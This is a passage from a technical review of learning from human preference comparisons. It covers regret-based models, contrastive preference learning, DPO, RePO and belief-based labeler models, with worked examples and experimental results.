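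Both interpretations lead to the same code and the same model, so the success of these systems cannot show which is right. Settling the question would require evidence about how their labelers judged responses, but the experiments on regret used a driving game. Comparing responses to the same prompt would not fully test the difference either, because the responses share a start state and its value cancels out.

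For the same reason, the comparisons do not determine how scores for different prompts relate to each other. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change any predicted choice. This does not matter when the model only has to choose among responses to that prompt. But if developers summed the scores over a conversation, the total would include these arbitrary amounts, which could reward the model for prolonging the conversation or cutting it short, as in the corridor.

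Developers often treat generating a response one word fragment at a time as a sequence of decisions. They apply reinforcement learning to it, with the learned score as the reward for the last fragment. But the user does not reply until the response is complete, so this is only a way to search for a high-scoring response. It works the same way whether the score represents a reward or an advantage.

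Knox and colleagues identify two cases in which the interpretation changes the method. If developers want a true reward function to use over several turns, they would need something like the successor-feature algorithm, probably with major extensions to handle language. If labelers compare stretches of several turns, then under the advantage interpretation developers would fit a score whose sum over each stretch predicts the labelers' choices, but would still choose each response by its own score.

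### Multi-turn training in 2026

Training that relies on human preferences still uses the one-step treatment in 2026. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes a standard setup in which a reward model fitted to comparisons gives each response a single score. The training algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each. The result is called the "advantage", but it compares a response with the average rather than the best. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, whereas subtracting the best score would give 0, −0.4 and −0.5. Subtracting the average also removes any arbitrary amount added to every score for a prompt, so this setup remains compatible with Knox and colleagues' interpretation.

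Agents that browse the web, write code or use other tools over many turns usually learn differently. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), many methods extend single-turn training by rewarding the trajectory as a whole. In *TreeHCA* (2026), for example, an automatic verifier gives 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for a failure. Such training takes later turns into account, so the puzzle about the discount factor does not arise. It also needs no model of a labeler's preferences, because the reward comes from a verifier.

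The difficulty is instead to work out which turns deserve credit for the result. The simplest methods give every turn in a trajectory the same advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that this discards all the evidence about what happened during the trajectory. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes an alternative, which estimates the value of each state and computes a separate advantage for each turn. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers several such methods, including some in which another language model judges each turn. *Stratagem* (2026) treats a complete response as one action, the same unit that Knox and colleagues use.

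These advantages generally depend on what the current policy would do next, not on the best possible continuation. *TreeHCA* defines the value of a turn as the probability of success if the current policy continues from there. A turn that raises this probability from 40 to 55 per cent has an advantage of 0.15, whereas an optimal advantage can never be positive.

One result from 2026 is closer to the argument about mistaking advantage for reward. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, study models whose training maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. They prove that if the trained policy π is optimal for this objective, then

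advantage(s,a) = β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. If the environment responds unpredictably, as users and tools do, the two models do not reveal the exact reward, but they still reveal the advantage.

Oh and colleagues used this quantity to score the steps of agents without training a separate reward model. On five benchmarks, it helped select the best of several attempts, predict whether an attempt would fail and locate the step that went wrong, and it outperformed reward models trained for the purpose. The quantity differs from negated regret because of the penalty. An action that the trained model takes twice as often as the reference model has an advantage of 0.69β, so a good action can score above 0. The formula also assumes that training has reached the optimum, and in practice the scores depend on the choice of reference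 model. If the reference model is too similar to the trained model, the ratio is nearly the same for good and bad actions, and if it is too different, the ratio mostly reflects differences unrelated to the task.

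## Learning a policy directly from comparisons

Inferring a reward function from regret is slow because it requires computing optimal values for each candidate reward function and then finding a policy for the chosen one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) removed both steps by training a policy directly on the comparisons, without learning a reward function. The method assumes the regret preference model, which depends on the reward function only through the optimal advantages. By changing the definition of "optimal", the method can compute those advantages from the policy's action probabilities.

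### From advantages to action probabilities

In entropy-regularised control, an agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. It maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [rₜ − α log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. An action that the agent takes with certainty earns no bonus, since log 1 is 0, while an action with probability 0.5 earns 0.69α. The temperature α sets how much unpredictability is worth compared with reward.

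In each state, the best policy now maximises the average of Q*(s,a) − α log π(a|s) over its own actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/α). This is the softmax rule from the background section, except that here it describes an optimal agent instead of an error-prone labeler. The value of the state is

V*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q*(s,a)/α)

with the sum running over the actions. Dividing each exponential by their sum then gives

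π*(a|s) = exp([Q*(s,a) − V*(s)]/α), and therefore A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

For example, suppose a state has two actions with Q* of 1 and 0, and α is 1. The value of the state is log(e + 1), or 1.31, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31. Their exponentials, 0.73 and 0.27, are the probabilities of the two actions. Oh and colleagues' formula for scoring the steps of trained agents uses the same identity, with a reference model added.

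Replacing each optimal advantage in the regret model with α log π(a|s) gives a segment the score

score = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ)

and the logistic rule turns the difference between two scores into a preference probability. Every quantity in the formula is now an output of the policy. There are no rewards, values or transitions to estimate, so training is ordinary supervised learning: adjust the policy until it gives the labeler's answers a high probability.

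For example, a comparison might involve two segments of two steps each, with α and γ both equal to 1. The current policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in the rejected segment 0.2 and 0.5. Each segment's score is the sum of its actions' log probabilities, so the exponential of the score is the product of the probabilities, which is 0.4 for the preferred segment and 0.1 for the rejected one. The preference probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

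Suppose both segments start in the same state, and their first actions are the only two available there. Raising the probability of the preferred action to 0.9 lowers that of the other to 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.11. The second steps cancel out because the policy assigns them equal probability.

Hejna and colleagues used α = 0.1 in most of their experiments. At that value, the original probabilities give a preference probability of only 53 per cent, so the policy must favour the preferred actions much more strongly to account for a confident labeler.

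### Regret without a mistake

Under the regularised definition, an action can have positive regret without being a mistake. If a state has two equally good actions and no others worth taking, the optimal policy gives each a probability of 0.5, so each has an advantage of α log 0.5 and a regret of 0.69α. The regret arises because the value of the state includes a bonus that the optimal agent earns for choosing at random, but the value of either action does not.

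These amounts add up over a segment. One flawless segment might pass through ten such forks, while another has a single good action in every state. Under the original definition, both have zero regret, so the model predicts that labelers will choose each half the time. Under the regularised definition with α = 1, the first has a regret of 6.9, and the model predicts that labelers will prefer the second 99.9 per cent of the time. At α = 0.1, the prediction is 67 per cent. Knox and colleagues' experiments with the delivery game measured regret without the bonus, so they provide no evidence for this prediction.

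### What the method guarantees

Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy when it has unlimited comparisons from a labeler who follows the regularised regret model. The best-fitting policy must then reproduce the labeler's preference probability for every pair. Because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, summing over every possible last action removes that step from the equations. Repeating this reduces the equations to single steps, at each of which α log π must equal the optimal advantage.

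The same constraint on the probabilities gives a second result, which holds for any amount of data. For any policy π̂ that training reaches, α log π̂ is the optimal advantage function of some reward function. One such reward function is α log π̂ itself. With this reward, an agent with policy π maximises the expected sum of α(log π̂ − log π). In each state, the expected value of this term is −α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to π̂, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so π̂ is the optimal policy.

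Hejna and colleagues call this property consistency. It removes the arbitrary constant that caused problems when agents treated a fitted advantage function as reward, because adding a constant to every log probability would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. However, consistency does not imply that a policy is good, since even a policy that picks actions at random is optimal for some reward function.

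### When comparisons are few

Real datasets leave most actions uncompared. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where labelers have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly. So does one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, because the fit depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. The second policy usually picks the action that nobody has judged, which in a robot could lead to states that the data do not cover.

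A policy can shift probability away from both segments without affecting the loss. Multiplying the rejected segment's score by a weight λ between 0 and 1 prevents this.

| Policy | Loss without the weight | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.43 |

Lowering both log probabilities by the same amount now reduces the preferred score by that amount but the rejected score by only half as much, so the loss rises. The weight therefore keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was good. The proof that the method recovers the optimal policy applies only without the weight.

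### The robot-arm experiments of 2023

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, they trained a policy to a success rate of roughly 50 per cent, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut out segments of 64 steps. A simulated labeler compared the segments by regret, which the researchers estimated with the value function of an expert policy that always succeeded.

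Estimating regret was difficult even with an expert available. The researchers tried several methods that should have given the same answer but gave different ones. The most reliable was the three-number formula for deterministic moves.

In the "dense" dataset, the labeler compared every pair among 2,500 segments, about three million in all. In the "sparse" dataset, it made 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments. The table gives success rates for policies that received exact positions rather than images.

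| Task | Successes in the recorded data | After dense comparisons | After sparse comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 56% | 80% | 83% |
| Button press | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Door open | 54% | 80% | 78% |
| Drawer open | 60% | 84% | 79% |
| Plate slide | 34% | 61% | 56% |
| Sweep into | 42% | 70% | 81% |

On every task, the policies thus outperformed the behaviour they learned from. These figures are the peaks of the average learning curves, so reaching them requires knowing when to stop training.

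The main baseline, P-IQL, first fits a reward function under the partial return model and then uses reinforcement learning on the recorded data. With regret-based labels, it uses an advantage function as the reward, which should not put it at a disadvantage. Contrastive preference learning still did better on five of the six tasks with either version of the data. When the policies learned from images, it did better on four tasks and tied on one with dense comparisons, and the two methods performed about equally with sparse ones. Contrastive preference learning also trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million, because P-IQL has to learn a reward function and two value functions as well as a policy.

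These results show that the method can learn from regret-based answers on tasks far larger than a grid. They provide no evidence about how people answer, because the simulated labeler was programmed to judge by regret. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset from simulated walking and hopping tasks. Because there were so few answers, the researchers first trained a model to predict which segment the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs.

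| Dataset (normalised score) | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The Preference Transformer, like P-IQL, learns a reward model first. Contrastive preference learning performed clearly better on one dataset and clearly worse on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers in the second dataset do not follow regret, because a single person gave them according to rules planned in advance.

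The method also has practical limits. It assumes a known discount factor, and scoring long segments takes a lot of memory.

### Judging an action by what its author does next

The optimal advantage judges each action as if the agent were to act optimally from then on. Recorded segments usually come from agents that do nothing of the kind. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should take account of the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the segment. They define the regret of a step as

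V*(s) − Q^π(s,a)

where Q^π(s,a) is the expected future reward from taking action a and then following the behaviour policy π. The usual definition has Q* in place of Q^π.

To motivate this change, Cho and colleagues describe a choice between two states. An optimal policy can earn 20 from the first state, while a weak policy does better from the second, earning 10. Comparisons therefore favour the first state when the runs come from the optimal policy and the second when they come from the weak one. A method that ignores which policy produced each run gets contradictory answers and may wrongly attribute them to chance in the environment. Cho and colleagues call this problem likelihood mismatch.

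The contradiction arises only if labelers judge a move by what the agent then achieves. A labeler who judges by optimal advantage would favour the first state in both sets of runs, because 20 is available from there whether or not the agent can earn it. The objection is therefore more a different hypothesis about labelers than a flaw in the definition of A*. That hypothesis is somewhat plausible, since Dandekar and colleagues found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their choices.

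The new regret splits into two parts:

V*(s) − Q^π(s,a) = [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)] + [Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a)]

The first bracket is the usual regret of the action. The second is the expected loss from the behaviour policy's later decisions. In entropy-regularised control, the first bracket equals −α log π*(a|s), as before. Cho and colleagues prove that the second equals α times the expected, discounted sum of the KL divergences from π to π* in the states that the behaviour policy goes on to visit:

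V*(s) − Q^π(s,a) = α [D(s,a) − log π*(a|s)]

where D(s,a) is that sum. If the optimal policy would choose between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the behaviour policy tosses a coin, that future state adds 0.51 to D before discounting. If the behaviour policy is itself optimal, D is zero and the two definitions agree.

Training uses the same logistic loss, with the learned policy in place of π*. The divergence term moves the learned policy towards the policy that produced each preferred segment and away from the policy that produced each rejected one. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset therefore limits how far the policy can improve, and recommend collecting comparisons of new behaviour.

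### Counting a later error twice

The difference between the definitions is easiest to see without the entropy bonus. For example, a run might have two steps, an optimal one followed by an error that lowers the return by 1. The behaviour policy always makes this error, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the return.

| Definition of regret | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
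| Usual, V* − Q* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative to the behaviour policy, V* − Q^π | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first step has a regret of 1 under the second definition because the error is still to come. That figure already includes the loss from the whole run, so adding the second step's regret counts the error twice.

Without discounting, an error that the policy is certain to make on the tenth step counts ten times, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose one ten-step run's only error is on the first step and reduces the return by 5, while another's only error is on the last step and reduces the return by 1. The usual regrets are 5 and 1, so the second run is better. Relative to the behaviour policies, the totals are 5 and 10, so the first is better. Even a ten-step segment with no errors can have a regret of 10 if its policy is about to make an error that reduces the return by 1 just after the segment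 ends, where the labeler cannot see it.

The repetition gives late errors extra weight, and Cho and colleagues offer no evidence from human choices to support this. It could model a viewer who foresees an error and marks down every step that leads to it, but that viewer would have to know the agent's habits. Using only the first step's regret would count the loss of the whole run once.

Their working algorithm limits the repetition by looking only L steps ahead. It averages the divergence over those steps instead of adding it up, and uses the rest of the recorded segment as a sample of what the policy does next. If the behaviour policy is unknown, the algorithm uses one that always takes the recorded actions. In that version, the log probability of the first action has weight 1, and the weight rises by 1/L with each step until it reaches 2 at step L + 1, where it stays. Apart from the first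 L steps, this is the contrastive preference learning loss with α doubled.

### Tests on mixed data

Cho and colleagues recorded new data for the same six robot-arm tasks. One set came from policies that succeed about 50 per cent of the time, and a mixed set added data from policies that succeed about 20 per cent of the time. The table averages the success rates they report across the six tasks. "Imitation" means copying the preferred segments.

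| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | Contrastive preference learning | Policy-labeled preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per task, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One policy per task, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

On the mixed data, the new method beat contrastive preference learning in all twelve combinations of task and dataset, and P-IQL in seven. It used about 6 per cent as many parameters as P-IQL. Assuming fixed actions instead of using the true behaviour policies lowered performance only slightly when the data came from one policy per task, but substantially when they mixed two.

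It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the new definition of regret. The gap to contrastive preference learning was already 17 to 21 percentage points with one policy per task, and mixing the policies widened it to between 23 and 26. On Hejna and colleagues' original data, the two methods performed about equally, at 65 and 64 per cent with dense comparisons.

The new recordings also include what happened after each success, which Hejna and colleagues had cut off, and Cho and colleagues' estimates of regret were probably noisier. Contrastive preference learning was very sensitive to the change of recordings. Its success rate fell from about 80 per cent to below 30 at bin picking, but rose from about 25 per cent to 64 at pressing a button.

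The simulated labeler also followed the older procedure, which scores segments with an expert's values regardless of who produced them. So the new method did better even on answers that fit the assumption about labelers behind contrastive preference learning. This suggests the divergence term helps by stabilising training rather than by describing the labeler more accurately. Both methods used α = 0.1, so running contrastive preference learning with α doubled would be a useful check.

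Cho and colleagues also tried learning while collecting new comparisons, a setting where the behaviour policy is always known. Starting from scratch, their method performed about as well as PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward function and begins with unsupervised exploration. The results depended heavily on which segments they compared.

### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models. It scores a response by α log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], where π_ref is again a reference model. If the preferred response is twice as probable as under the reference model and the rejected one half as probable, the predicted probability of the preference at α = 1 is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their approach. In this case,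 each segment is a single complete response, both responses answer the same prompt, and the objective penalises departures from the reference model instead of rewarding randomness. Regret and partial return then give identical predictions, so DPO's success is not evidence for one preference model over the other. Applying the same score to segments of several steps gives a version of contrastive preference learning with a reference policy.

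### RePO and language models

Kim and colleagues, who include Cho, brought regret relative to a behaviour policy to language models in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), treats each word fragment, or token, as an action. With μ as the behaviour policy, the regret of a token is

α [D(s,a) − log (π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))]

where D is the same sum of divergences, now from μ to π*. The second term is DPO's score for a single token. The first again covers what the model that wrote the response would do next.

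The argument about chance in the environment no longer applies, because adding a given token to a text always has the same outcome. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their claim that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue.

In practice, RePO averages the divergence over the tokens that remain in the response. When the behaviour policy is unknown, a simpler version, RePO_det, again assumes a policy that always produces the recorded text. The repeated counting then gives later tokens much more weight. In a response of 500 tokens, the log probability of the last token has nearly eight times the weight of the first token's, and that of a token in the middle has 1.7 times. In a response to a mathematics problem, the heaviest weights fall on the final answer.

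Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on two sets of comparisons. The first has 16,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, written by four other models and scored by GPT-5-mini. The second has more than 60,000 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, which an automatic check marked right or wrong. Neither set contains human judgements, so the experiments test the training method but not the claim about human judgement.

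The baselines included DPO, three of its variants (IPO, RPO and TDPO), and KTO. KTO learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels and uses ideas from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. It was the strongest baseline on most tests.

| Benchmark (per cent) | Model | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
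| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO throughout the table, often by a wide margin. Its results against KTO were mixed, and when Kim and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with five random seeds, KTO led on four of the five benchmarks for the larger model. The mathematics comparison also gave RePO an advantage, because the researchers tuned settings only for their own two versions and gave the baselines a learning rate ten times lower. Since KTO does about as well without using regret, RePO's gains over DPO are weak evidence that regret is the reason.

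RePO_det made it possible to train models from other families on the same data. It raised the GSM8K score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 20 to 62 per cent, compared with 45 for DPO and 62 for KTO. For the instruction-tuned version, it raised the MATH score from 42 to 46 per cent but lowered the GSM8K score from 82 to 80.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether RePO already favours complete answers. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and added about 30,000 training pairs in which the full solution was preferred to the shortened one. For the smaller model, this raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent and left RePO's at about 80. They conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for complete answers that DPO must learn from extra data. The heavy weight on final tokens could explain such a preference. However, the size of DPO's gain is doubtful, because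 DPO scores 77.3 per cent without the extra pairs in their main results.

### Adding labels for safety

A comparison between two segments does not show whether either is acceptable, since the better one may still end in a collision. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore also label each segment "safe" or "unsafe". Their method, PreSa, minimises the loss of contrastive preference learning with a reference policy, subject to the constraint that the policy's segment scores separate safe segments from unsafe ones with a given average confidence. During training, the algorithm gives the constraint more weight whenever the policy violates it.

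On simulated driving and movement tasks, PreSa's average cost for unsafe behaviour was between 0.29 and 0.78 across three groups of tasks, below the permitted limit of 1. A method that learned separate reward and cost models averaged between 1.28 and 1.71, though it also received more reward. PreSa still exceeded the limit on three of the ten tasks that Gong and colleagues list from one group. In a small driving test with human feedback and 60 runs per method, 85 per cent of PreSa's runs were safe, compared with 77 per cent for contrastive preference learning trained on people's overall preferences, a difference of about five runs.

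PreSa's simulated labelers compared segments by cumulative reward, although its loss assumes that they compare by regret. Gong and colleagues justify this by arguing that the optimal advantage is a reshaped reward and leads to the same policy. But two reward functions with the same optimal policy can rank short segments differently, as they do for the two walks from the centre of the nine-cell grid. PreSa's results therefore show that the loss can work when labelers do not judge by regret, at least on tasks with frequent rewards.

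## When the person comparing does not expect optimal behaviour

The regret model assumes that labelers recognise optimal behaviour and judge each action as if optimal behaviour will follow. Knox and colleagues compare the first assumption to a common one in imitation learning, that people can demonstrate a task well or nearly so. The first assumption held up fairly well in the delivery game, although the best route was usually hard to find. The second assumption is easier to doubt. For example, a passenger who watches a learner driver overtake a lorry may think that overtaking would be right for a skilled driver and still wish the learner had stayed behind.

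### The agent that the labeler imagines

In the belief-based preference model of Dandekar and colleagues, labelers judge actions by what they expect the agent to do after training. If b is the policy they imagine, then without discounting and at temperature 1,

P(1 over 2) = logistic(Σ Aᵇ over segment 1 − Σ Aᵇ over segment 2), where Aᵇ(s,a) = Qᵇ(s,a) − Vᵇ(s)

Qᵇ(s,a) is the expected future reward from taking action a and then following b, and Vᵇ(s) is the expected future reward from following b straight away. If b is optimal, this is the regret model. Otherwise an action can score above zero by beating the labeler's expectations, and an agent that behaves exactly as badly as expected scores zero on average. (Cho and colleagues also dropped the optimal continuation, but they used the policy that produced the recording and kept V* as the benchmark.)

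Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the model with a choice between a safe action, worth 0, and a risky action that leads to a second decision. One option in that decision wins some amount, say 1, and the other loses the same amount. Nothing in the environment is random, so the only risk is that the agent will choose badly. If the labeler expects a wrong choice with probability p, the risky action is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

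| Expected chance of error | Value of the risky action | Chance that the labeler prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 73% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | −0.4 | 40% |

If a risky action gains W when it succeeds and loses L when it fails, it is worse on average than the safe action once the chance of error exceeds W/(W + L). This threshold is one half when W and L are equal. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. If taking the short road safely gains 10 and falling loses 990, the threshold is 1 per cent.

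Suppose a labeler assumes the agent will play perfectly and so prefers the risky action, but the trained agent errs 70 per cent of the time. The agent then averages −0.4, when the safe action would have given it 0. If a labeler instead expects 70 per cent errors and so prefers the safe action, but the agent would err only 10 per cent of the time, the agent misses out on an average reward of 0.8.

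### How much a wrong belief can cost

For a given set of pairs, Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one whose answers lead to the best policy that training can reach. They don't propose computing it. It serves as a reference point for a bound. If the labeler's estimate of one action's value in one state differs from the ideal by δ, then

return after training ≥ return with ideal answers − δ/(1 − γ)

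At γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 can cause a loss of at most 10. In this worst case, the agent spends all its time in the state that the labeler misjudged. If it spends only 5 per cent of its discounted time there, the limit falls to 0.5. If the labeler misjudges several states, the total loss is the sum of the losses for each state, weighted by the time the agent spends there.

Many misjudgements do no harm because they leave the labeler's preferred action unchanged. In the example, a labeler who puts the chance of error at 40 per cent when it is 10 per cent undervalues the risky action by 0.6 but still prefers it. The bound assumes one-step segments, noise-free answers, and a policy that stores a separate action for every state and follows every answer. Dandekar and colleagues extend it to noisy answers, but not to neural networks, where a wrong answer about one state can change behaviour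 in others.

They then tested mismatched beliefs in a seven-by-seven grid where the goal lies six cells from the start along one edge, with two cliff cells in between. The agent acted at random with probability ε, and simulated labelers assumed a probability that could differ from ε. The agent learned from their comparisons of 100 random trajectories, using contrastive preference learning. The table gives average returns over 20 repetitions.

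| Randomness assumed by labelers | Agent with ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the highest return for three of the four agents, although at ε = 0.3 its lead was within the margin of error. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that assuming optimal behaviour can hinder an unreliable agent, which ends up walking too close to the cliffs. But in their results, overestimating an agent seems safer than underestimating it. Assuming that an agent was flawless lowered the return by at most about 1.1 compared with the best alternative, while assuming that a flawless agent would make errors lowered it by 4.4 to 6.2. A larger penalty for falling or a larger reward for reaching the goal could change that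 balance.

### Do people's answers depend on the agent's ability?

Dandekar and colleagues tested this with videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned people to watch a video of a car driving well and overtaking safely, a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, knowing that their answers would help improve a self-driving car. All the clips showed legal driving. In each pair, the car covered the same route, once faster and once more cautiously. In one pair, for example, it overtook a slow car in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

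Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group. They averaged only the answers each person gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash favours caution more is 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

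The regret model with a fixed environment predicts no difference, since the videos changed neither the clips nor the rules of the road. But watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general without changing what they expect of this car. To check what people believed, the researchers asked them which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the written answers for safety. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which is consistent with a change of belief, although people who have just watched a crash would probably mention it either way. The researchers did not fit the belief-based model to the answers or train a car on them.

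Older evidence comes from a different kind of feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well. In the third it always took the acceptable route, which avoided the green cells but was longer than necessary, and people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

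| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People seem to have compared the dog's steps with both the best step and its current policy. Their praise after bad behaviour is hard to explain if they used only the best step as the standard. If they had used only the current policy, a dog that repeated its acceptable route should have scored about zero, but people marked it down.

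### Separating goals from mistaken beliefs

Labelers can also be wrong about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy designed bootstrapped return so that an observer could still infer the labeler's goal. It adds the labeler's own estimate of the end state's value to the partial return. The observer fits a reward function r and a value function V to the labeler's choices, then discards V and trains the agent on r in the real environment.

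In the eight-cell corridor, a labeler might wrongly believe that a step left from cell 1 leads into the goal in cell 8. This labeler values cell 1 at −1 and cell 5 at −3. From cell 3, two steps left score −2 − 1 = −3 and two steps right score −2 − 3 = −5, so the labeler usually prefers going left. To explain this preference, an observer who fits the regret model with the correct transitions has to infer a reward at the left end that does not exist. An observer who uses bootstrapped return can instead attribute the preference to the value the labeler gives cell 1.

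Other comparisons show which explanation is right. In one segment, the walker goes from cell 3 to cell 1, and in another it goes from cell 2 to cell 1 and then bumps into the wall. Both segments end in cell 1, so that cell's value cancels out, and the labeler picks each segment half the time. The observer learns that the bump has the same penalty as a step and no bonus. An agent trained on this reward walks right.

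Marklund and Van Roy support the model with a theorem that rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the labeler's preferences over entire futures. The second is that the labeler prefers one segment to another exactly when its imagined continuation would be better. The imagined policy and transitions can be wrong, but they must be the same for every segment. Under these axioms, if a pair r and V reproduces the preferences, r ranks entire futures correctly. The second axiom also requires labelers to regard a segment's effects as temporary, so it fits irreversible damage poorly.

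In a simulation, two labelers wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of answers. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, which is a lot for a grid of 25 cells. Learning was faster when both paths in a pair ended in the same state, because the value of that state, V, cancels out of the comparison.

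Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the labeler and the observer use different models. The table shows whether an unlimited number of choices yields a reward function that matches the labeler's goal.

| Labeler chooses by | Observer fits partial return | Observer fits regret | Observer fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct |
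| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The middle row limits the claim about separating goals from beliefs. A labeler who judges decisions and believes in the link from cell 1 regards the bump as a perfect action even after seeing it fail. The fitted reward then gives no penalty for bumping but penalizes walking right from cell 3, so the agent pushes against the wall forever. Bootstrapped return avoids this only if labelers judge the events they see, and the experiments with the delivery game did not settle whether they do.

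Labelers may also misjudge what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to model what evaluators believe an agent did and treat their feedback as a judgement of that behaviour, though so far only in theory. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that people may also attach rewards to their own understanding of the situation, which need not match the states that the observer records.

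### SP3O and the policy on display

The method of Assmus and colleagues, SP3O, instead supposes that labelers estimate the prospects of the policy they are watching. For a segment of L steps produced by policy π, the score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻² rₗ₋₁ + γᴸ⁻¹ [Q^π(last state, last action) + error]

The error can take any value up to a fixed limit. The model lies between partial return and regret. Like bootstrapped return, it leaves out the value of the starting state.

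SP3O learns without a reward model. It collects several answers about each pair of segments and converts the share favouring one segment into a difference in scores, so 73 per cent in favour means a difference of about 1. It then adjusts the policy slightly towards the better segments, records new behaviour and repeats the process.

Longer segments reduce the weight of a labeler's error about the future, but they allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time, which makes the estimate noisier. At γ = 0.99, the error keeps 96 per cent of its weight with five-step segments and 61 per cent with 50-step ones. On a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the viewing time available.

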